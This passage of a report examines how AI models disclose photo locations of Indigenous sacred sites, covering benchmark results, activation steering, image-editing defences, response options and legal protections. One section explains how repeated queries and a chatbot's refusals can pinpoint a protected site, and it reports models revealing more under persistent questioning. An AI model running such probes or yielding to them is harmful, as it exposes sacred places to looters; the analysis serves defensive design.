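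The team tested 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier. When asked where a photograph was taken, the best model, OpenAI's o3, matched the annotators' chosen level of detail for only 49.7% of the photographs. GPT-5 gave too much detail for 47.6% and too little for 7.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 was far more cautious, giving too much detail for 11.5% and too little for 39.2%.

Most models disclosed more under persistent questioning. When the researchers asked o3 for the country first and then for the exact location, it gave too much detail for 60.4% of the photographs, up from 38.9%. The annotators had ruled out giving an exact location for only about 60% of the photographs, so o3 disclosed too much for nearly all of them.

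### Steering a model towards the right level of detail

In October 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues reported a way to correct such answers without retraining the model (*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*). They used 1,198 of the labelled photographs: 717 to build the method, 238 to adjust its settings and 243 to test it.

A model represents a photograph and a question internally as long lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers found that the hidden state just before the answer contained useful information about the right level of detail. A simple formula applied to that hidden state chose the same level of detail as the annotators for 54–59% of the photographs, depending on the model, while the models' own answers matched the annotators' level for only 28–47%. The method uses this information in two stages.

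The first stage chooses a level. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each of the three labels and used the differences between the averages to find a single direction, a, that runs from "exact place" to "withhold". If h is the hidden state for a new photograph and h̄ is the average over all the photographs used to build the method, the photograph's score is:

u = (h − h̄) · a

Two cut-off values divide the scores into three levels. If the score is high, the model should withhold the location. If it is in the middle, the model should give the country or city, and if it is low, the model can give the exact place.

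The second stage changes the answer. The researchers had each model answer normally, sorted the answers by how much detail they gave, and averaged the hidden states for each group. Subtracting the average for country-or-city answers from the average for withheld answers gives a list of numbers, v, that pushes the model towards saying less. As the model writes each word of a new answer, the method replaces its hidden state h with:

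h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. A similar list pushes towards an exact answer when one is appropriate for the photograph. If the method has chosen country or city, it does not push the model.

The table shows the percentage of test photographs for which each model gave too much or too little detail, before and after steering. The last column covers only photographs whose location the annotators wanted withheld, and shows how often the model disclosed it.

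| Model | Too much detail | Too little detail | Disclosed when it should withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.0 → 16.9 | 37.0 → 28.9 | 54.1 → 33.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.6 → 30.7 | 9.1 → 10.8 | 82.7 → 54.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 40.7 → 28.0 | 20.6 → 17.7 | 83.7 → 53.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2 → 18.8 | 40.8 → 27.1 | 61.7 → 33.7 |

Steering reduced over-disclosure in all four models and under-disclosure in three of them, so it did more than make the models cautious. A fixed privacy instruction also reduced over-disclosure in every model, but it increased under-disclosure in all of them and doubled it in Llama.

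The steered models still chose the wrong level for more than 40% of the photographs. Part of the problem was the first stage, which picked the right level only 56–65% of the time. Even when the researchers supplied the correct level, the answers matched it for only 65–74% of the photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, did better than steering on Qwen3.5 and Llama. On InstructBLIP, fine-tuning cut accuracy on a general test of questions about images to 44%, compared with 75% under steering.

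All four are small models that anyone can download, so a user can run them without the steering, just as a user can run Whisper without the setting that blocks Māori. Chen and colleagues did not test the steering on a large commercial model.

### Whose norms do the labels encode?

Steering moves a model towards the annotators' labels, so it can only be as good as those labels. Yang and colleagues based the rules for withholding on European data protection law, an American law on children's privacy and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They used the covenant's articles on privacy and on limits to free expression, but not Article 27, which protects the right of minorities to enjoy their own culture and is more relevant to a sacred place.

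The annotators' guide states that images of scenery or landmarks are "generally safer to disclose" than images of people. Someone applying the guide to a photograph of the rock-art panel would probably decide that the panel was distinctive, that the photographer meant to show it and that nobody was in the picture. Under the guide, the right answer would then be the exact location. A model that withheld it would lose marks for under-disclosure, and steering would push that model to disclose more.

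If the photograph showed a ceremony in front of the panel, the guide would call for withholding the location, because it treats religious gatherings and minority groups' events as sensitive. This rule protects the people at the ceremony but not the place, so a looter could still get the location from a photograph of the panel with no people in it.

The choice of photographs has the same bias. The team selected images with something sensitive in them, such as a face, a protest or a private home, and filtered out the others, such as "pure scenery". A photograph of an empty sacred site would probably have been excluded. In this test, the theory's "subject" is also anyone the photograph depicts, so a picture without people has no subject whose expectations could count.

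In a trial on 200 photographs, two annotators agreed closely on the right level, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they applied the guide consistently, but their shared answers could still be wrong by the custodians' rules. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured average expectations and suggest that future research study how norms vary across cultures.

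The steering method would work with other labels. Chen and colleagues rebuilt it for a different test using 303 photographs. A community could therefore, in principle, label a few hundred pictures of its own country and have a developer use them to steer a model. The three levels would need changing, since "country or city" can give away a place's location almost exactly when the nearest settlement is small. The developer would also receive photographs showing which places the community most wanted to hide.

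### Editing the photograph

Other researchers have tried to protect photographs before anyone gives them to a model. In *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026), the photograph's owner chooses how much location detail to reveal, and software finds and paints over clues that would reveal more. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview placed 40.2% of the original photographs within half a kilometre of their true location, but only 14.6% of the edited ones.

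Two unrelated systems share the name *GeoCloak*. The one by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) edits small clues such as street signs and subtly disturbs the rest of the image. It cut the share of photographs that models placed in the right city from 41.2% to 9.9%, and typically cost 32 cents and took eight minutes per picture. The other, by Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), can also add a false clue. After one such edit, a model identified a street in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, as being in Bucharest. Wang and colleagues slightly alter the whole image, after which commercial models could place fewer than 5% of photographs within a kilometre of their true location.

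These tools suit a photographer who doesn't want strangers to know where she lives. They do much less for a community whose place other people photograph, because each photographer has to choose to use them. Suppose ten visitors post pictures of the same panel after running them through VeilLens. If each picture still has a 14.6% chance of giving the panel away, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is:

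1 − (1 − 0.146)¹⁰ ≈ 79%

A remote panel would probably be harder to locate than the photographs in that test, but the community would be lucky if all ten visitors used the software.

The panel itself may also be the best clue to the location, and the software can't remove it without ruining the picture. Wu and colleagues excluded photographs dominated by famous landmarks because, they reasoned, people who take them probably want to share the location. This is reasonable for the Eiffel Tower, but when a visitor wants to share the location of a sacred place, its custodians may not agree. False clues could also send people to the wrong place.

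A hosting platform is in a better position to help because it could apply the same edits to every picture of a place. Xu et al. and Wang et al. both list platforms as possible defenders. But the platform would first need to know which place to protect.

### Answer, coarsen, refuse or refer?

If a company's AI system recognises a place that may be restricted, the company can have it give the exact location, give only a large area around it, refuse to answer, or refer the user to the custodians. The table shows how each response would affect a looter, a tourist, a planner checking a building site, and a member of the community the place belongs to.

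| Response | Looter | Tourist | Planner | Community member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Can go straight there | Can visit, perhaps without learning the rules | Can avoid the place, if the answer is right | May learn something her people's rules withhold from her |
| Coarsen | Has to search, or find more clues | Learns the region and whose country it is | Can't tell whether the building site is affected | Learns little |
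| Refuse | Tries another model, and may take the refusal as a hint | Doesn't learn that there are rules | May assume that nothing is there | Has a company deny her knowledge that may be hers |
| Refer | Has to approach the people who guard the place | Can ask for permission or a guide | Can find out where not to dig | Can ask someone who knows what she may hear |

Giving the exact location helps looters most and is less useful to planners than it seems, because an inferred location can be wrong by many kilometres. A planner who relied on one might move a road onto the site. Refusing to answer could be worse for the planner, who may start digging because nobody mentioned a problem.

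Coarsening works well for the tourist, who can learn that the region has rock art and who its custodians are without getting directions to a panel. Only referral could help the planner, the tourist and the community member without giving the looter the location.

The company also has to choose one response for all four people, because it can't tell them apart. A looter can claim to be a planner. Verified accounts would help. OpenAI already makes case-by-case exceptions to some of its rules for approved partners, and a developer could similarly let a heritage office see more than the public if the custodians agreed.

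Referral, like a silent file, depends on custodians having time to reply, and a popular chatbot could send a small council thousands of questions about a single panel. The system may also name the wrong council. Even when it names the right one, a looter can learn from the referral that the panel is in that council's territory.

The best default is probably to give only a broad location and refer the user to a relevant body. For a picture of rock art, the system could name a broad region, explain that some places have rules about visiting, and give the contact for a body that covers the whole region. For a building project, it should always send the planner to the official process, whether or not it recognises a site. Because the advice is the same for an empty field and a burial ground, it doesn't reveal whether a site is there.

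### How a protected list becomes a map

A company that wants its AI system to withhold particular places might ask communities for a list of them. Anyone who stole the list would know the locations that communities most want to protect. To keep the list up to date, the company would also have to ask communities regularly to disclose more secret places.

A thief might be able to find a listed site without stealing the list. Suppose the list contains one site somewhere in a 20-by-20-kilometre square, and a chatbot answers questions about every place in the square except that one. A program could ask about each square kilometre in turn and find the site from the chatbot's refusal, in at most 400 questions. If the chatbot also refused questions about any larger area that contained the site, the program could halve the area each time. It would need at most nine questions, because 2⁹ = 512, which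 is more than 400.

A single refusal can also confirm a guess. Suppose a looter thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain canyon contains a burial cave. The chatbot refuses to discuss every canyon that does contain one, and also refuses for 2% of ordinary canyons by mistake. If it refuses to discuss this canyon, the chance that the looter is right rises to:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 85%

If the chatbot refused for half of all ordinary canyons, the same refusal would raise the chance to only 18%. If it refused for every canyon, the looter would learn nothing, but hikers and schoolchildren would get no answers either. Refusals therefore protect a secret better when the chatbot also refuses many harmless questions.

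A company can avoid much of this by listing the places it may name instead of those it must hide. By default, it would give only an approximate location for every rock-art panel and burial place. The list would contain only exceptions that custodians have already published, such as the places named in Ngāi Tahu's atlas, so anyone who stole it would find only public information.

The default depends on recognising the type of place, so it would miss a sacred spring that looks like any other spring. To protect such a place, a community might still have to tell the company something about it. Mushkani's atlas of AI projects accepts requests to redact or restrict its records, and a developer could offer communities a similar service. The requests would have to be private, because a public request to hide a spring would draw attention to it. A community could also reveal less by asking for protection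 over a wide area, with the same trade-off as New Zealand's silent files.

None of this binds a developer that doesn't take part. If one chatbot withholds a location, a looter can still get it from another that provides it.

### When withholding erases a people

Hiding everything about Indigenous places would be simple and prevent many leaks, but it would also harm peoples who want their names and stories known. A company that checked only for leaks would miss this harm. For example, a chatbot might tell a student the settlers' name for a valley and the date of its first farm, but nothing about the people who lived there before the settlers and still do.

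*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a study in Hawaiʻi, suggests why the company's reviewers might not notice the problem. In March 2025, the researchers held four workshops with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu. They showed the teachers material from ChatGPT and Gemini and asked what tools would help them find mistakes in it. The study was about lessons rather than locations, but reviewers need the same kind of knowledge to check answers about places.

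One teacher found that accounts of the American takeover of Hawaiʻi left out Queen Liliʻuokalani's perspective, and another said that AI denied events that teachers knew had happened. Teachers also objected to pictures that made Hawaiian culture look like a thing of the past. When one group asked for an image of hukilau, a Hawaiian way of fishing, they first got something like an old line drawing and had to change the request to get a modern scene.

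Other mistakes were hard to see without local knowledge. One teacher used ChatGPT to organise moʻolelo, or traditional stories, for the school year. It mixed up a story about Māui finding the islands with one about Māui and the sun, and the teacher noticed only because the class had read the right one. Another teacher pointed out that "somebody in Kansas" who had never been to Hawaiʻi might accept an AI-generated picture of a Hawaiian classroom.

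Living nearby didn't always equip people to spot errors or agree on what was biased. The researchers showed teachers a faulty image of an ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Teachers in one workshop had never heard of the object. In another, a Native Hawaiian teacher rejected the picture and predicted that many new teachers from the mainland would use it "without thinking twice". Most people found a maths puzzle about picking pineapples offensive because of the plantations' role in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, but some saw no bias in it.

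A developer's reviewers are likely to resemble the person in Kansas. They could confirm that a chatbot had withheld a burial ground's location, but not that it had also left out the name of a mountain whose people teach that name to every visitor. Anyone with a map may be able to spot a leaked location, but finding omissions requires different reviewers, because mainly people who know what is missing will notice them.

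One remedy is for a chatbot to withhold the location of graves in a valley but still identify the people whose country it is, use the names they have published, and mention that they still live there. This works less well for a community that has published nothing, either by choice or for lack of money, because the chatbot would have only outsiders' accounts to draw on.

The teachers wanted a tool that could help with those accounts by showing who wrote a source and who taught that person. Versions of a story differ, and the teachers judged a version by the line of people who had passed it on. For a question about a place, such a tool could show whether a name came from a tribe's own atlas or from a travel blog. Zhao and colleagues sketched the tool but didn't build or test it, and they expect it to be difficult to trace an AI answer to its sources.

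They also proposed a shared database in which teachers could report bad answers and more experienced community members could check the reports. The teachers agreed that the community should control the database but disagreed about who should act for the community. One workshop favoured the state's education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. A company that wanted Hawaiian advice on which places to name would have to decide which of these bodies to ask.

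## What can a community enforce in law?

If a company refuses to withhold a location, a community can stop it only with a binding law, a contract or physical control of the data. The documents that describe Indigenous data rights most fully, such as the CARE Principles and the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, don't bind companies. Copyright, confidentiality and contract law do, but each covers only part of what a community may want to protect.

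Suppose a company trains a chatbot on the anthropologist's 1935 book, and the chatbot tells strangers how to get to the spring. The community wants the company to stop giving out the location and to leave the story out of its next model.

### What have states promised?

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, though all four have since endorsed it. Four articles matter most for stories and places:

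- **Article 11** covers the right to practise and protect a culture, including its historical sites, ceremonies and literature. States must provide redress for cultural, intellectual, religious or spiritual property that others took without free, prior and informed consent, or in violation of the people's own laws.
- **Article 12** covers spiritual traditions and includes a right to "have access in privacy" to religious and cultural sites.
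- **Article 31** covers control over cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions, and over the intellectual property in them. States must take effective measures to protect these rights.
- **Article 32** requires states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, in order to obtain their consent, before approving a project that affects their lands or other resources.

These articles fit the case of the spring quite well. The story is an oral tradition under article 31. The anthropologist never asked the man's people for consent, so they could seek redress under article 11. If they hold ceremonies at the spring, a chatbot that sends strangers there also makes it harder to have the privacy that article 12 describes.

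None of the four articles mentions data or AI. A draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2025), a panel of seven experts, treats a right to data as implied by several other articles, including the one on self-determination. The final version, *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), came with formal advice, which states are free to ignore. Kasosi (2025) argues in *Indigenous Peoples and AI* that data is a resource under article 32, so nobody should use Indigenous data without consent. This goes further than the article does, because its duty to consult concerns projects that a state approves, and developers seldom need a state's approval to train a model.

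The Declaration is a resolution, not a treaty. Lawyers debate whether parts of it have become customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty. Even then, its duties would fall on states, so the community can't sue the chatbot company for breaching article 31. It can press its government for a law that puts the article into effect. Canada has partly done this through a 2021 act that commits the federal government to making its laws consistent with the Declaration.

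### The duty to consult

Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, which Brazil's archaeologists cited against OpenAI's contest, is a binding treaty. About two dozen countries have ratified it, most of them in Latin America, but Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand have not.

Under article 6, a government must consult the peoples concerned, through their representative institutions, whenever it considers a law or an administrative decision that may affect them directly. It must consult in good faith and aim to reach agreement or consent. A government that has consulted properly can often go ahead without agreement, so the peoples concerned do not usually have a veto.

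Courts in countries that ratified the convention can enforce this duty by suspending whatever the government approved. In 2017, Guatemala's Supreme Court suspended the licence of the Escobal silver mine in a case about the government's failure to consult the Xinka people. The convention did not bind the mining company, but the company couldn't operate without a licence.

An AI company usually has no such licence to lose. If it wanted to dig at the spring, it would need a permit, and the government would have to consult the community first. But it needs no official permission to analyse a satellite image of the spring from an office in another country. A government could change this by requiring a permit for archaeological searches that use remote-sensing data. This requirement would also trigger the duty to consult.

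### Why does somebody else usually own the copyright?

Copyright binds companies directly, and courts can enforce it by awarding damages and ordering a company to stop infringing. But it generally protects only works fixed in a form such as a book or recording. Spano and Zhang (2025), in *Indigenous data sovereignty in intangible cultural heritage governance*, cite the legal scholar Pınar Oruç's argument that an outsider who documents an oral tradition becomes the author of that version. The anthropologist who wrote down the story of the spring had copyright in it, but the man who told it probably did not.

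The anthropologist's copyright may also have expired. Many countries protect a book for 70 years after its author's death, so if the anthropologist died in 1950, protection in those countries ended in 2020. In the United States, a book first published there in 1935 stays in copyright until the end of 2030 if the owner renewed it. The community could ask the heirs to transfer the US copyright, but it would last only about four more years.

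Even those rights would not cover the location itself, because it is a fact. The owner might have a claim if the chatbot reproduced a page of the book, but probably not if it described the route in its own words or gave only coordinates.

The EU's database right gives some protection to collections of facts. For 15 years, someone who has invested substantially in a database can stop others from extracting a large part of it. A Sámi organisation in Sweden or Finland could use this right to protect an atlas of place names, but the right wouldn't stop an AI system from working out a single location from other sources. American law has no equivalent.

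An Australian court has recognised that a group can have some say over a copyright that one of its members owns. In *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998), a company had printed fabric with an artist's painting of a waterhole that was important to the Ganalbingu people. The judge ruled that the artist owed the clan a duty not to exploit the work in ways that broke its law, but didn't accept that the clan co-owned the copyright. If the artist had failed to act against the company, the clan might have been able to sue. This duty is useful when the copyright owner belongs to the community, but it would be hard to extend to an anthropologist who never accepted the community's law.

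New Zealand also has Māori committees that advise the commissioners of trade marks and patents on whether an application conflicts with Māori values. They could object if a company applied to register the spring's name as a brand, but not if it trained a model, which involves no such application. Spano and Zhang also point out that software can have its own copyright, whoever makes it. The company could therefore own rights in a model trained on the community's story even if the community owned none in the story itself.

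### Is training an infringement?

Even if a community does own its recordings, a developer might be allowed to train AI on them without its permission. American copyright law has an exception called fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. The first American appeals court to consider whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the developer on 29 September 2026. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the developer, a start-up called Ross Intelligence, had built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, short summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database.

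The ruling may not help much against a chatbot. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed the case was not about generative AI, though lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases soon. In June 2025, two federal judges in California had ruled that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them.

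Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the appeals court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Merger matters for stories about places because there are few ways to write "follow the creek to the second fork". If courts apply the rule narrowly, copyright is more likely to protect a written description of a route. The stronger right would go to whoever wrote the description, whether that was the community or an outsider.

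### Who can opt out of text and data mining?

Some countries have copyright exceptions that allow text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The EU created two in 2019. The first lets universities, libraries and museums mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and copyright owners can't opt out. The second lets anyone else mine such works for any purpose, including commercial AI training, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For online material, the owner has to do this in a form that software can read.

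The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting the opt-out and to publish a summary of their training data. This gives some legal weight to signals that crawler operators could otherwise ignore. But a community probably can't tell from a summary of the main collections and websites whether a model was trained on one old book.

The opt-out also belongs to the copyright owner, so it gives a community no control over material it doesn't own. Te Hiku Media could use it for its own recordings, but the people of the spring could not use it for the 1935 book. Once the book's copyright has expired, nobody can. The exceptions also weaken a community's control over the material it does own.

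Japan allows most copying for data analysis unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, and it has no general opt-out. Australia's government ruled out a text-and-data-mining exception in October 2025. A developer could train in whichever country has the most favourable rules, although the EU wants companies that sell models in its market to respect opt-outs wherever they train.

### Secrets told in confidence

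Confidentiality law can protect information that copyright can't. In *Foster v Mountford* (1976), Pitjantjatjara men went to court in Australia's Northern Territory over a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford. The book revealed what elders had told him in confidence in 1940 about sites and objects of deep religious importance. The court stopped sales of the book in the territory, accepting that the community could suffer serious harm if the secrets reached people forbidden to know them under Pitjantjatjara law.

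The court's approach is much closer to how restricted knowledge works. The court protected what the elders had said, even though it was old and Mountford had written the book. It also took seriously a harm that depended on who read the book.

The same argument would probably fail for the spring. Confidentiality law protects information only while it remains fairly secret, and the story has been in print since 1935. The person using it must also have known, or had good reason to know, that it was confidential. A developer that collected the book with billions of other pages could plausibly deny this. The community would have a better case if someone leaked an unpublished recording and the developer kept using it after the community had explained what it was.

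Locations that an AI system infers are even harder to protect. If a system works out where a culturally important spring is from satellite images and public maps, nobody has told the company behind it a secret. The community could ask a court to extend the law of confidence to the inferred location, perhaps after warning the company of the harm, but the company would have a strong argument that it had broken no confidence. Neither privacy law nor the American laws on confidential sites would normally cover a chatbot's answer about the spring.

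### A treaty about patents

In May 2024, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, adopted the Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge. The treaty deals with patents for inventions based on genetic material from plants, animals or other organisms, or on traditional knowledge connected with that material. According to WIPO's summary, patent applicants must disclose where the genetic material came from and which Indigenous people or local community provided the knowledge, or state that they don't know.

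Suppose the story of the spring mentions a medicinal plant growing beside it. If a company used an AI system to find the remedy in the old book and based a patented drug on it, the treaty could require the company to name the community. It would not require the company to get consent or share the profits. Patent offices wouldn't have to check the disclosure, and except in cases of fraud, they couldn't cancel a patent solely because the applicant left the information out. The treaty wouldn't apply if the story contained no such knowledge. It also wouldn't cover training a chatbot or publishing a location, because neither involves a patent application.

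AI could also make the duty harder to enforce. Margo Bagley of Emory University warns that AI may speed up the search for drugs based on traditional medicine but make the knowledge holders' contributions harder to trace (reported in WHO, 2026). A company might not know that its model's suggestion came from a community's remedy.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs 15 parties and had four by July 2026, according to Open AIR (2026). Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge* gives the dates: Malawi joined in December 2024, Uganda in July 2025, Albania in March 2026 and Peru in July 2026. That is four in about 26 months. At the same rate, the other 11 would take:

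11 × 26 ÷ 4 ≈ 72 months, or about six years

Several more countries are reportedly preparing to join the treaty, so it could take effect sooner. Its members are due to review it four years after it takes effect, and may then consider new technologies and other kinds of intellectual property.

The treaty also encourages countries to set up databases of genetic resources and related knowledge for patent offices to search. These could help stop a company from patenting an old remedy as new. But a database that records which people use which plant, and where it grows, could also reveal where cultural sites are, so communities would need a say in what goes into it.

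Stories fit better into WIPO's separate negotiations on traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions, which include music, art and oral tradition. The committee running these negotiations has been meeting since 2000. In March 2026, it discussed who should benefit from protection and what should qualify, but Third World Network (2026) reports that it reached no consensus and forwarded the drafts unchanged. The Council of the EU (2025) wants any agreement to be non-binding. Donations paid for only two Indigenous or local community representatives to attend the March session, according to WIPO's *IGC 52 Summary* (2026).

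### What a contract can add

A contract can cover things these laws leave out. A community could let a company use its recordings on condition that the company doesn't train other models on them, publish the locations of places in the community's territory, or infer those locations from other data. If the company broke the agreement, the community could end it and sue. But a contract normally binds only those who sign it, so it doesn't restrict a company that never asked for permission.

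Spano and Zhang's two case studies show that what a community can enforce depends heavily on who holds the data and who signs the agreement. In 2018, the American translation company Lionbridge offered Māori academics and radio groups $45 an hour for recordings of te reo Māori. Te Hiku Media could refuse because it had its own archive and was building its own software. A speaker who needed the money and had no other way to support the language would have found it harder to refuse.

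The second case is a partnership between Microsoft and the government of Nunavut, a Canadian territory where about 80% of people are Inuit. They had worked together to restore the government's computers after a ransomware attack in 2019. In January 2021, Microsoft added Inuktitut, an Inuit language, to its translation software. It later added Inuinnaqtun, an endangered Inuit language, with the help of the Kitikmeot Heritage Society, and released text-to-speech software in December 2024.

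The partnership allowed Nunavut to use the translator in public services, which matters to residents who speak mainly an Inuit language. Microsoft supplied expensive technology that the territory would have struggled to build. Spano and Zhang argue that a government partner can also oversee the company and put the public's interests first.

However, they found it unclear how far Inuit own the data or can decide what Microsoft does with it. If a government signs a contract that protects Inuit speakers but doesn't enforce it, the speakers may have no right to enforce it themselves. Nunavut is also unusual because many of its officials are Inuit. Elsewhere, a community might have to rely on a government with which it has a land dispute.

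Translating software can also take language experts away from other work, including storytelling. In an earlier project, finished in 2009, experts at the Pirurvik Centre, an Inuit language organisation, helped Microsoft translate Windows and Office into Inuktitut. The centre's co-founder Gavin Nesbitt said he would not recommend such work for a language without "spare capacity", because it can occupy the best language experts for months or years. Nunavut never used the software on a large scale.

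Spano and Zhang propose building Indigenous data sovereignty into such partnerships from the start. For a project about places, the community itself should sign the contract. The contract should specify who owns the recordings, what the company may train, who can inspect its work and what it must delete at the end. Deletion is difficult once a model has been trained on the recordings, so the contract might also have to require the company to hand over the model or stop using it.

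In the United States, a contract can also help a tribe apply its own law. Under *Montana v. United States*, a 1981 Supreme Court decision, tribes generally have limited civil authority over non-members on land that non-members own. One exception covers non-members who enter into agreements with the tribe. A tribe's research code is therefore more likely to bind a company that has signed a contract with the tribe than one that has only scraped the tribe's website.

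### A standard and a data commons

Contracts are easier to write when both sides can refer to the same technical standard. In November 2025, IEEE (2025), a professional body for engineers, published IEEE 2890, a standard for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data. It describes how to record their connections to data and embed that record digitally. Stephanie Russo Carroll, who co-led the workshop that drafted CARE, chaired its working group.

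According to Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process* (2025), the standard covers historical collections as well as new data. Its definition of "data actors" includes applications and other machines, but the people in charge of them are responsible for recording provenance. Under the standard, the developer could therefore have been responsible for recording whose story was in the 1935 book, but would still have had to find that out.

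IEEE 2890 is a recommended practice, so a company can ignore it without breaking any law. It could become binding if a funder, university or government required it in a contract. Carroll calls provenance a first step towards letting Indigenous peoples govern their data. According to IEEE's abstract, the standard connects data "to people and place". For a restricted site, the provenance record should work like a finding aid.

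Communities also need money and staff to use these tools. On 22 September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre, were due to host a lunch on Indigenous data commons in New York for about 15 to 20 people. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* defines a data commons as a framework through which a community collectively decides how others can access and use its data, with benefits returning to the community.

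The three organisations had already launched a training programme to help Indigenous-led teams plan such commons. The GovLab (2026) reports 180 applications from more than 50 countries, but the programme has room for only five or six teams. It offers six months of workshops and advice, then a chance to present proposals to funders, but it doesn't fund or build the commons itself.

A data commons would enforce its rules through contracts, licences and control of the servers, not through a new legal right, so those rules would be as hard to enforce against outsiders as Te Hiku's licence. It could still strengthen a community's position by giving companies one body to negotiate with and giving the community legal and technical help. For stories about places, it would need to let a clan keep its material separate, because letting everyone in the commons search that material might break the clan's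 rules.

### Has a court applied Indigenous data rights to an AI developer?

A news search found no court ruling, statute or regulator's decision that applies Indigenous data rights to an AI developer. The search could easily have missed one, especially from a tribal court or a small regulator. The Brazilian investigation of OpenAI's contest could still lead to one.

In the closest court case the search found, a First Nation is challenging a licence to supply water to a data centre planned by the businessman Kevin O'Leary in Alberta, Canada (Mach, 2026, *First Nation's lawsuit challenging license to divert water*). The court ruled that O'Leary's company isn't a party to the case and so can't ask for its dismissal. As with the Guatemalan mine, the community could challenge a government decision. There may be no comparable decision to challenge when a developer scrapes a story or a chatbot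 names a spring.

The table compares the main options for a community with a complaint about an AI company.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Does it reach training? | Does it reach inferred locations? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration | States, mainly as a political commitment | Arguably, under article 31 | Arguably, under articles 12 and 31 | None directly against a company |
| ILO Convention 169 | States that ratified it | Only if it involves a government decision | Only if it involves a government decision | A court may suspend a permit |
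| Copyright | Anyone who copies a protected work | Sometimes, depending on the country | No | Damages or an order to stop, for the copyright owner |
| EU text-mining opt-out | Anyone mining works under EU law | Yes, if the copyright owner opts out | No | A copyright claim, or action by an AI regulator |
| Confidentiality law | People who know the information is confidential | Possibly, if the material is still secret | Probably not, if the clues are public | Damages or an order to stop |
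| WIPO treaty | Nobody yet; its member states once in force | No | No | Penalties for failing to disclose in a patent application |
| IEEE 2890 | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | It covers record-keeping | Only as record-keeping, if at all | None of its own |
| Contract, community licence or data commons | Those who agree to the terms | Yes, if the terms cover it | Yes, if the terms cover it | Ending access, damages or an order to stop |
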